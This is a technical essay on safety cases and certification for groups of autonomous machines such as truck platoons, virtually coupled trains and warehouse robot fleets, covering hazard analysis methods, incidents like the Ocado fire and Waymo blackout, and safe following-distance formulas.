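# Assurance and certification of cyber-physical systems built from interacting autonomous agents

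## What a safety case has to show for a group of autonomous machines

Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software reads sensors and drives motors, brakes or valves, so a software error can injure someone. Cars, infusion pumps and railway signalling are examples. Assurance means collecting evidence that such a system is safe and arguing from that evidence. Certification is an authorised body's formal decision that the system meets stated requirements.

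Assurance and certification developed around single products. Some newer systems consist of several machines that each sense, decide and act, and the set's behavior depends on how the machines react to one another. Here "group" means the whole set and "member" means one machine in it. A regulator who has examined every member still has to ask whether the group is safe, and answering that question takes a longer argument.

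### Three groups

A platoon is a line of road vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control, linked by radio, such as three trucks driving 15 metres apart on a motorway. A two-truck platoon already carries freight on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis. AASHTO Journal's *Ohio DOT, Indiana DOT Help Test Autonomous Trucks* describes equipment from Kratos Defense that lets the lead driver control the second truck's speed and direction. Professional drivers sit in both cabs and can take over, according to Air Freight News. Research designs leave more control to the following vehicles. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) model each vehicle as a separate software agent that makes its own decisions, and argue that those decisions must be certified before platoons go on the road.

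In virtual coupling, the rail equivalent of truck platooning, a radio link replaces the mechanical coupler and the trains run as one formation. In April 2025 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran two regional trains 15 to 80 metres apart at 10 to 25 km/h on a closed site in the Netherlands, with drivers at the controls. Trains ordinarily need several hundred metres to a kilometre to brake (DLR, 2025). At line speed, a train 50 metres behind another could not stop in time if the train in front stopped dead. Its safety would depend on the front train also needing distance to stop, and on the rear train receiving a signal as soon as the front train began to brake.

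Railways also use the name "virtual coupling" for much wider spacing. Богданов (2026), in *КрасЖД рассказала о технологии виртуальной сцепки для грузовых составов*, reported that the Krasnoyarsk Railway in Siberia sent out 7,351 freight trains by virtual coupling in the first ten months of 2026, at intervals of 8 minutes instead of the usual 12 or 13. At 60 km/h, a train travels 8 kilometres in 8 minutes, far more than it needs to stop, so the service provides little evidence about trains 50 metres apart. However, ПРАЙМ's *РЖД планируют оснастить тепловозы на БАМе системой виртуальной сцепки* (2026) describes tests in which the following diesel locomotive ran entirely under automatic control.

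The third group is a team of warehouse robots. Amazon has deployed a million robots and directs their movement with an AI system, DeepFleet, that GeekWire compares to a traffic controller. In other designs, which engineers call swarms, each robot acts on local information with no central controller. In both designs the robots share floor space and can collide. In July 2021 three grocery-picking robots collided at a London warehouse of the online supermarket Ocado and started a fire (Bateman 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots ran on, but according to ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*, about 800 workers were evacuated.

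### Agents, hazards and risk

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. An agent is a piece of software that has this ability and pursues goals over time while responding to events. A multiagent system contains several agents, which interact by sending messages or by changing the surroundings they share. Autonomy is a matter of degree. For example, a robot may plan its own path towards a goal that a remote controller has set.

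A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In a platoon, a gap too short to stop in is a hazard, and the collision that may follow is the accident. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

Engineers use safety integrity levels to specify how reliable a protective function must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and level 4 fewer than one in 100 million. ISO 26262, which adapts that standard to road vehicles, has its own scale from A to D. Engineers assign a level to each function, such as braking when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a limit, by judging how much harm a failure could do. That judgement may be different for a group, since a braking fault that endangers one truck on an empty road endangers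 three in a platoon.

### A safety case for one truck

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British industries have written safety cases for over 50 years, according to *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues. ISO 26262 requires one for road vehicles, and UL 4600 prescribes what a case for an autonomous vehicle must contain (*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, 2022). The method is also well established in the nuclear, railway and medical industries. A NASA report quoted in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes it as the most suitable way to set out the arguments for increasingly autonomous aircraft.

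A safety case starts from one broad claim. The argument divides that claim into narrower ones, giving the reason for the division, until a piece of evidence can directly support each of the narrowest claims. The case also records the context and assumptions. A much simplified case for a single driverless truck might run as follows.

- Claim: driving itself between two depots on a stated stretch of motorway, in daylight and without snow, the truck poses a tolerable risk of harm over its service life.
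- Argument: the engineers have found the truck's hazards, and the truck controls each of them.
  - Sub-claim: the list of hazards is complete enough. Evidence: the hazard analysis and a comparison with crash records for the route.
  - Sub-claim: the truck always keeps enough distance to stop. Assumption: the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Evidence: brake tests with full and empty trailers, sensor range measurements, and a proof about the rule that sets the distance.
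  - Sub-claim: after a sensor or computer fails, the truck still comes to a safe stop. Evidence: trials in which engineers cause such failures on purpose.

Real cases are far longer. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary case for airport surface surveillance that fills 200 pages. The paper calls a gap or doubt in the claims, reasoning or evidence an "assurance deficit", and a reviewer's job is mostly to find these deficits. Wassyng and colleagues, who have read confidential industrial cases, found that companies tended to write them late in development to satisfy a certifier. The cases set no criteria in advance for what would count as good enough evidence, and they left out the reasoning connecting the evidence to the claims. One early case claimed, in effect, only that the company had followed an accepted process.

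Companies now build safety cases for driverless trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that Kodiak AI put its long-haul safety case at 93% complete in September 2026, with commercial service due by the end of the year. That percentage measures how much of the argument the company has finished rather than how much risk remains, and the unfinished 7% may be the hardest part.

### Why approving each machine does not approve the group

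The distance claim in the truck's safety case holds only for gaps that are safe without relying on other vehicles. If the truck brakes at 5.2 m/s² and reacts in half a second, then at 90 km/h it needs a gap of about 34 metres behind a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². Trucks in a platoon drive 15 metres apart. This shorter gap can be safe only because the truck ahead brakes more gently than the assumed 8 m/s² and signals by radio when it starts braking. The following truck's safety case contains no evidence that the truck ahead will do either.

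Nor is it enough to test the trucks together once. Take three trucks at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 15 metres apart, each starting to brake 0.2 seconds after the one ahead. The front truck brakes at 7.0 m/s², the middle one at 6.0 and the rear one at 5.2. A follower that brakes no harder than the truck ahead stops in time if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b_F} \le g + \frac{v^2}{2b_L},$$

where $v$ is the common speed, $\tau$ the reaction delay, $g$ the gap, and $b_F$ and $b_L$ the braking rates of the follower and of the truck ahead. The left side is the distance the follower needs and the right side is the distance it has. The middle truck needs 57.1 metres and has 59.6. The rear truck needs 65.1 and has 67.1. The platoon is safe, barely.

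Then the middle truck takes an exit, and the rear truck closes up to 15 metres behind the front one. The rear truck still needs 65.1 metres to make an emergency stop but now has only 59.6, so it hits the front truck. Neither remaining truck has changed or broken down, and each was safe when paired with the middle truck.

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that two machines that are each safe alongside a common reference machine are not necessarily safe alongside each other. They also simulated warehouse robots on a grid. The robots planned their paths identically and differed only in which of eight nearby cells they checked for other robots before moving, which gives 256 designs. Only 38 designs worked with copies of themselves, reaching their goals without collisions or long delays, and the largest set of designs that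 could mix freely had five members. A robot that yields to the left and one that yields to the right will sooner or later collide, although either rule works well in a fleet that shares it. The simulated robots were far simpler than commercial ones, so the counts are a poor guide to real warehouses, but the conflict between rules does not depend on that simplicity.

The membership of a group changes all the time. Xinhua's *China Focus* describes a December 2025 trial in Inner Mongolia in which seven 5,000-tonne coal trains set out from four stations, joined into one virtually coupled formation on the way and separated on arrival. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that, in safety practice, a change in a system's operating context calls for fresh assurance. Nobody can rewrite a 200-page safety case each time a train joins, so it has to cover in advance every formation the operator allows.

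Members may also come from different makers. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021) offers a way to assess a platoon that mixes, say, BMW and GM cars, provided the assessors have the functional architecture of every participant. That condition is demanding, and Li and colleagues assume instead that developers keep their designs confidential. They add that one over-the-air update can change two million vehicles overnight. An assessment made before an update may therefore no longer describe the vehicles on the road.

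Messages make the members even more dependent on one another. *Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a platoon leader that wrongly commands its followers to accelerate. A follower that promptly obeys is working as designed, but its obedience may cause the platoon to crash.

### The claim for the group and its six premises

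The top claim of a group's safety case can have the same form as the truck's, namely that the members' joint behaviour poses a tolerable risk of harm to the people in and around the group, in the stated environment and in every formation the operator allows. Six premises have to hold before anyone should accept this claim.

| | Premise | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineers have found the group's hazards. | An analysis of the interactions between members, including faults that spread, checked against incident records |
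| 2 | The duties members owe one another, taken together, make the group safe. | A proof, or a search through all allowed formations, that no hazard arises while every member keeps its duties |
| 3 | Each member performs its duties. | Proofs about its decision software, with physical tests and deliberately caused faults for the hardware |
| 4 | The assumptions hold in operation, and someone or something checks them. | Records from monitors of gaps, brakes and message delays, and tests of the fallback when a check fails |
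| 5 | The evidence is strong enough for the risk level claimed. | Failure statistics with stated confidence, and independent review of the models and proofs |
| 6 | Someone is answerable for the whole. | A named organisation with legal responsibility and the power to refuse a member, a formation or an update |

The first four premises make up the technical argument. The group stays out of danger if the list of hazards is complete, the duties rule out every hazard on it, every member keeps its duties, and the world is as the duties assume. Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, the three trucks violated no duty when the middle one left, but their duties were inadequate because none limited how hard a truck could brake or required the rear one to check which vehicle was now in front of it. Engineers write such duties as contracts, which state what a member assumes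 about the others and what it guarantees in return.

The list of hazards may be the weakest part of the safety case. According to Fisher and colleagues, current approval practice often assumes that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. New members and new software make the last assumption harder to defend. Some hazards also come from emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between members and appears in no single member's specification.

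Evidence about individual machines is easier to get than evidence about groups. For a robot that grasps space debris, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists formal requirements, proofs, monitoring and fault trials, and identifies moving from simulation to hardware as an open problem. Even strong evidence of this kind can be narrow. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a formally verified monitor for a nuclear inspection robot and evaluates it on one requirement, that the robot stop when it comes too close to an obstacle. According to the paper, a full safety argument would also need safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance, and the method gives no guarantee for the system as a whole, even with only one robot.

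A safety case has to show that its evidence is strong enough, as well as of the right kind. The Ohio and Indiana trucks had covered about 2,700 miles in platooning mode by August 2025, according to CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project*. At 60 miles an hour, that is about 45 hours of driving. A function at integrity level 3 must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. So little road experience cannot support that claim, so the safety case has to rely mostly on analysis and on tests of the parts.

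The last premise is legal and organisational. *Challenges for modelling and analysis in embedded systems and systems-of-systems design* (2013) notes that cooperative cruise control, in which cars adjust their speed using data from other vehicles and the roadside, has parts that belong to different owners. It predicts disputes over liability when false data leads to an accident. The answerable organisation also has to act before any accident. When the middle truck left, the front truck's owner knew how hard it could brake and the rear truck's owner knew how far it needed to stop. Someone had to know both figures and have the authority to keep the two trucks more than 15 metres apart.

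## Hazards that no single machine has

The first premise of a safety case for a group of machines is that the engineers have found the group's hazards. As with the three trucks, some of these hazards appear only when someone examines the machines together, and this is hardest when nobody owns them all.

### Who runs the members

Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) reserves the term "system of systems" for groups whose members are operationally and managerially independent. Operational independence means that each member would still do something useful if the group broke up. Managerial independence means that the members' owners acquire them separately and keep running them at least partly for their own purposes. The group's size, its complexity and the distance between its members do not matter. A network of radars and missile batteries under separate commands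 qualifies, but a missile does not, because its motor and sensor are useless apart.

Maier divided systems of systems into directed, collaborative and virtual kinds, according to who controls them. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) added a fourth kind, acknowledged, which the department found increasingly common in its programmes.

| Kind | Who controls it | A transport example |
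|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the group for a set purpose, and members normally follow. | One haulier's trucks, platooning under its control room |
| Acknowledged | The group has a manager and a budget, but members keep their own owners and change only by agreement. | A railway's virtual-coupling programme that uses several operators' trains |
| Collaborative | Members cooperate voluntarily for an agreed purpose, and nobody can compel them. | Rival hauliers' trucks that platoon under a shared radio standard |
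| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose. | Robotaxis, private cars, ambulances and traffic lights in one city |

Maier warned that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe, and may count on unreliable cooperation between organisations. Builders of a platoon would make this mistake if their safety case relied on every rival haulier to report worn brakes promptly.

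Shared control also removes the usual starting point for hazard analysis. For a car, engineers can set safety goals for the whole vehicle and pass requirements down to its parts. Kabir and Papadopoulos point out in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that connected traffic has no top level at which to set such goals, because no member has authority over the others.

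A warehouse fleet with one owner fails Maier's second criterion, so it is not a system of systems, but it can still have group hazards. These hazards come from the interaction between machines, and separate ownership makes them harder to find and fix.

### What "emergent" means

Emergent behaviour is often the reason for building a group. In a 2015 research agenda, SICS Swedish ICT used the term for the new capability that independent systems provide by cooperating. For example, trucks save fuel by driving close together. The term is less clear when applied to hazards, because people use it for three different things.

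Some behaviour is unforeseen only because nobody on the project thought of it, and a better analysis could reveal it. Other behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Even someone who knows every rule the members follow cannot forecast it for long, because tiny errors in measuring the starting state keep growing. A third kind is absent from any one member's specification but can be worked out by reading the specifications together. The rear truck's collision was of this third kind, since it could be calculated from two braking rates, a speed, a delay and a gap.

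The remedy for an "emergent" hazard depends on why the analysis missed it, which the label alone does not explain. If nobody foresaw the hazard, a wider search may find it. If the separate specifications leave it out, a joint analysis will find it. If it is impossible to predict, engineers can still impose limits that hold whatever the individual machines do, such as a rule that two robots may never occupy the same floor cell.

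System-wide failures can occur with or without central control. Maier noted that the Internet's routing rules, which each node applies locally, are prone to network-wide collapse unless engineers choose the parameters carefully. The telephone system of the time had much stronger central control but also suffered wide-area blackouts.

### Starting from functions and faults

Carmakers usually begin with the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262. Engineers list the vehicle's functions and imagine each one failing in a particular driving situation. They then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The three ratings determine the integrity level.

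The obvious way to extend this to a platoon is to add the group's functions to the list. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* identifies nine functions from the vehicle's perspective and six from the group's. One of the six, "change leader", has four hazards. A list of what each vehicle does alone would probably omit it, since changing the leader takes at least two vehicles. ENSEMBLE, a European project on platoons of mixed truck brands, sorted malfunctions under headings such as braking, steering and radio communication, with a separate heading for those caused by common failures.

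This method has trouble with hazards in which nothing fails. In a study of truck platooning for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, researchers could bring all but a few hazards down to the lowest integrity level. The exceptions included a motorcycle cutting in between two trucks and a difference in tyre wear between the leading and following trucks. A follower with more worn tyres needs more road to stop, even if both trucks' tyres are legal. The researchers therefore added an analysis under ISO 21448, a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise while equipment works as designed.

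They also drew fault trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a collision within the platoon, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. When several failures must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

Suppose a follower misses the braking of the truck ahead only when its radio and its radar both fail, and each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each device's failures come from a shared power supply that disables both. With $p$ for the failure probability of one device and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the probability of losing both is about

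$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 \approx 5 \times 10^{-6},$$

or one trip in 200,000, which is 500 times worse. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several things at once. Groups are especially exposed to it, since their members often share a design, a software version and a control centre. A fault tree reveals the shared cause only if somebody thought to draw it.

Fault trees are also poor at showing the order and timing of events. *Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis* describes a tool that links fault trees to two other methods, one of which traces each component failure forwards to its effects. Combining the three methods should leave fewer gaps, but the tool still searches for faults, and none of the three trucks had a fault.

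### Starting from commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control instead. The analysts name the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint on the system. Next they draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. They then examine every command on the diagram. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

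- giving it creates a hazard;
- not giving it creates a hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or out of sequence;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Finally the analysts ask what could bring each unsafe case about. A broken part is one possible answer among many.

In a group, many of the commands are messages between members. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* uses the example of a remote operator taking over an automated vehicle from fleet control, and asks questions about each message in the exchange, such as what happens if it is lost.

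In the joining procedure that Kamali and colleagues describe, a vehicle requests a place in the platoon from its leader, say in front of vehicle X. The leader instructs X to increase its spacing. When the leader receives confirmation that X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, it sends the joining vehicle an agreement, and that vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. The hazard in the table below is that a vehicle ends up too close to the one in front to stop safely.

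| Control action | Unsafe timing | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader sends the agreement to join | Too early, before X has opened the gap | Leader takes X's receipt of the command as proof that the gap exists | Leader sends the agreement only after X reports a measured gap |
| Driver changes lane | Too late, after X has closed up again | Heavy traffic delays the driver, and the agreement never expires | The agreement expires after a set time, and X holds the gap until then |
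| X holds the wider gap | Stops too soon, while the new vehicle is still moving across | A routine "close up" message overrides the earlier command | X closes up only after the leader confirms that the join is complete or cancelled |
| New vehicle switches on automatic steering | Too early, before it is close behind the right vehicle | Its sensor has locked on to a vehicle in the next lane | Steering control starts only after a check of lane, distance and the identity of the vehicle ahead |
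| Leader tells X how hard the new vehicle can brake | Too late, after X has closed up behind it | The message is lost, or the designers never included one | X keeps a gap that is safe behind any permitted vehicle until the figure arrives |

The last row would have caught the problem with the three trucks. None of the five rows needs a mechanical fault.

STPA does not determine how large a gap must be or from which positions a merge can end safely, so these need separate analysis. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) considers a vehicle that merges in front of a platoon and seeks the starting conditions from which the first follower can still keep a safe distance. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is tolerable.

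The results of STPA depend heavily on the people who carry it out. In *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems*, the analysts brainstorm causes and then arrange them in a network to see which matter most. The analysis therefore leaves out any cause that nobody mentions and any dependency that nobody draws on the control diagram.

### Three incidents

#### Ocado, July 2021

Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the London warehouse fire to a collision between three robots and gives no reason for the collision. The London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 100 firefighters attended and took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

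According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, each robot needs clearance before it moves to a new place on the grid, and it reports each square as clear once it has left. This is meant to prevent collisions even if a robot breaks down. The collision therefore means that either a robot moved without clearance, which would point to a fault in that robot, or the system cleared a square that was still occupied, which would point to a fault in the interaction between the robots and their controller. The public account does not establish which happened. An analysis of one robot could have revealed that a robot may overrun its square or catch fire after an impact, but not an error in how the controller allocates squares.

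Euronews (2019) reported that an earlier Ocado fire, at Andover in 2019, began when an electrical fault in a battery charging unit set light to the plastic lid of a robot, according to the company's findings. An ordinary analysis of the charger and the robot could have found this hazard, unlike the one at Erith. Ocado removed the lids and added smoke detectors. It credits measures from its 2019 safety review with helping to contain the Erith fire, though they did nothing to prevent collisions.

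#### The Orlando drone show, December 2024

At a light show with 500 drones over a lake in Orlando, Florida, drones collided just after take-off and fell. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes a rushed set-up in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. A few drones failed to accept their launch data, and the crew did not have all 500 on the network until about five minutes before the show. Nobody sent the file containing the final flight paths. The show's layout was also 7 degrees out of alignment, and the crew had set the geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps drones away from the audience, at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

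The preliminary findings point to a shared dependency. All the drones relied on the same preparation on the ground, so each could work perfectly and still be in danger. The 7-degree alignment error also weakened the safeguard by bringing the fence too close to the audience. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. An analysis of one drone would probably have found that it may stray and recommended a fence, but could easily have missed that one mistake on the ground can misplace both the drones and the fence. An analyst using STPA would have considered mistakes on the ground if the diagram included the ground crew, since "the crew does not send the file" is a plain case of a command not given.

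After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish because he judged that pausing the show and recovering them would be more dangerous. A single drone in trouble can usually land immediately, but when hundreds are flying on crossing paths, landing may cause more collisions.

The operator has since proposed more time for set-up, a second person to confirm each step, and more training. All three still rely on people to notice that the file is missing, which would be unnecessary if the launch system could not start without it.

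#### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while requests for confirmation piled up. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all of them at dark signals. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the requests began to surge.

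SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 vehicles that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

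Cars that each behave as designed can produce such a jam, as a small calculation shows. The figures are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per vehicle. Suppose 800 cars share 20 workers, who need 30 seconds per request and can therefore answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car drives for 40 minutes between requests, so the workers receive at most 20 requests a minute and the cars hardly wait. In a blackout each car drives for only 10 minutes between requests. If no car had to wait, there would be 80 requests a minute, twice what the workers can answer. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, which together make 40 requests a minute. The other 400 are stopped, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer.

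The cause was again mainly shared dependencies. A power failure put out the traffic lights for all the cars at once, and all the cars relied on the same remote staff. Interaction between the cars then made things worse. Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. He suspected that this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

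An analysis of one car would have found the late reply but could well have judged it harmless, since stopping to ask is cautious for one car on an ordinary day. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, warn that behaviour specified as safe under normal conditions may become unsafe in unforeseen ones. Here the conditions included the size of the fleet. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and admitted afterwards that they needed to change to match its current scale.

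### Whether the list can ever be complete

Kabir and Papadopoulos argue that no list of a group's hazards can be complete. Connected traffic has infinitely many possible configurations, so any safety model engineers build in advance will omit some of them, and the system cannot be fully certified before it operates.

The argument is right about configurations but proves less about hazards, because one hazard can cover infinitely many configurations. "A gap too short to stop in" applies to a platoon of any length and any mixture of brands. Proofs can be similarly general. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* looks for rules under which safety between the merging vehicle and the first follower guarantees safety all the way down the platoon. Operators can also limit the configurations by refusing any formation that the safety case does not cover, though they lose some of the flexibility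 that made the group attractive.

Harms that nobody listed are harder to handle, because no proof can show that the list covers everything people care about. An analysis that counted only collisions as accidents could classify a stationary taxi as safe even when it was delaying an ambulance.

An NHTSA researcher told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that repeated rounds of analysis and real-world testing can uncover previously unknown unsafe scenarios. However, this process doesn't show how many remain undiscovered.

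Another approach is to keep checking during operation. SafeCOP, a European research project, proposed a monitor that detects abnormal behaviour and switches the group to a degraded mode. Kabir and Papadopoulos suggest that each member carry a model of its own failures and exchange information with the others. In their example, three factory robots work together to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. The model's output shows whether the present arrangement can do the job, whether another could, or whether work must stop. The output was correct in six invented scenarios without a list of arrangements made in advance, so such a monitor can cope with arrangements that nobody foresaw. It cannot cope with kinds of harm that nobody specified, because it relies on the designers' definition of correct operation, which in this example was drilling, inserting and tightening in that order.

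The engineers can therefore defend only a limited version of the first premise, which is that they have searched for stated kinds of harm, across stated formations and shared dependencies, by more than one method, and will revise their list of hazards after every incident. People disagree about how far one incident should widen the search. Waymo told the California regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address, and that the company had already made improvements. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), thinks regulators should now demand proof that the fleet can handle an earthquake.

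Koopman's argument is stronger, because Waymo's main remedy also has a shared dependency. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that the company can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars need not request help at dark traffic lights. That message travels over a wireless network, and an earthquake could knock out the network and the power together.

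## Road platoons: safe following distance and disturbances that grow

Even with a good list of hazards, a safety case needs its second premise, that the members' duties to one another are enough to make the group safe. In a road platoon, the main duty is to keep the right distance. This must prevent any vehicle from hitting the one ahead when that one brakes hard, and it must prevent a small change of speed at the front from growing as it passes down the line. Engineers call the second property string stability. The two properties need different mathematics and tests, and a platoon can have either without the other.

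### The following-distance formula

Rearranging the stopping condition from the three-truck example gives the smallest safe gap. With a common speed $v$, a response delay $\rho$, and braking rates $b_F$ for the follower and $b_L$ for the truck ahead, it is

$$g = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_F}-\frac{1}{b_L}\right).$$

The first term is the distance the following truck covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the extra distance it needs if its brakes are weaker. At 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² behind one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 8.2 metres for the difference in brakes. If it responds to a radio message within 0.1 seconds, it needs another 2.2 metres, for a total of 10.4. If it relies on a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, it needs another 33.3 metres instead, for a total of 41.5, about 31 metres more than with the radio link.

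The formula compares only the points where the two trucks come to rest. That is sufficient when the follower brakes no harder than the truck ahead, because the gap then never widens while they brake and is smallest at the end. When the follower has the better brakes, the trucks may touch on the way. Take a front truck that brakes at 5 m/s² and a follower that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second. At 80 km/h the formula gives minus 3 metres, as if the trucks could drive bumper to bumper. But by the time the follower starts to brake it has already closed 0.6 metres and is 2.5 m/s faster than the front truck, and it closes another 1.6 metres before the speeds match. It needs 2.2 metres. In such cases the required gap is

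$$g = \frac{b_L\, b_F\, \rho^2}{2\,(b_F-b_L)},$$

provided the speeds match before the front truck has stopped. A safety case that allows trucks to join in any order has to check both formulas.

### Why brakes matter more than radio

Once the delay is down to 0.1 seconds, a faster radio can shorten the required gap by at most 2.2 metres at 80 km/h. Small errors in the assumed braking rates can add more than that. If the follower in the first example brakes at only 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 5.5 metres more, as much as a quarter of a second of extra delay would add. If the front truck also brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 6, the required gap is 22 metres rather than 10.

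Real trucks differ in braking by more than this. In *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck*, from the European ENSEMBLE project, Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) take 8 m/s² as the hardest a truck can brake, while a truck can pass a European roadworthiness test at 5 m/s². They simulated a platoon whose front truck braked at 8 m/s² from 90 km/h, with a radio delay of 0.2 seconds and followers with different brakes.

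| Follower brakes at | Time gap it needs | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 7.5 m |
| 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.8 s | 20 m |
| 5 m/s² | 1.2 s | 30 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.8 s | 45 m |

The following-distance formula reproduces these figures, leaving a metre or two between the trucks when they stop. The radio delay accounts for 5 of the 30 metres in the fourth row, and the brakes account for more than 23.

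An earlier European proposal, *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP* by Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo, assumes that every truck's maximum braking is between 5 and 8 m/s² and allows a gap of 5 metres while the radio works well. By the same check, if the truck in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, 5 metres is enough only below about 37 km/h.

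A truck could in principle measure its own braking ability and report it, but Mascalchi and colleagues found no sensor or algorithm that estimates it reliably. The anti-lock system can measure the road's grip only when the truck is already using all of it. Braking ability also depends on brake temperature, load, tyre wear and tyre type. From 80 km/h on a wet road, a truck with tyres in the best European wet-grip class can stop in up to 25 metres less than one with tyres in the worst. Platooning can also weaken the brakes, because a truck close behind another gets less cooling air and hot brakes lose force.

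A mismatch in braking requires a larger gap on slippery roads. If snow cuts the grip of both trucks in the first example to 40%, they brake at 2.0 and 2.4 m/s², and the required gap grows from 10 to 23 metres even though the ratio between their braking rates hasn't changed. Widening the gaps also takes time. Mascalchi and colleagues describe a three-truck platoon that widens its gaps by 10 metres, one after the other and without braking sharply. This takes about 40 seconds, so the platoon would need a warning some 900 metres before it reached the ice.

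### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to turn such a formula into a rule for all traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and try to define "reasonable" precisely enough for software. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS aims only for a car that never causes an accident.

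Their rule for following another vehicle uses a more cautious version of the formula:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and the brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to $a$ throughout its response time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front vehicle brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. If $a$ is 1 m/s², the driver who needed 42 metres now needs 50.

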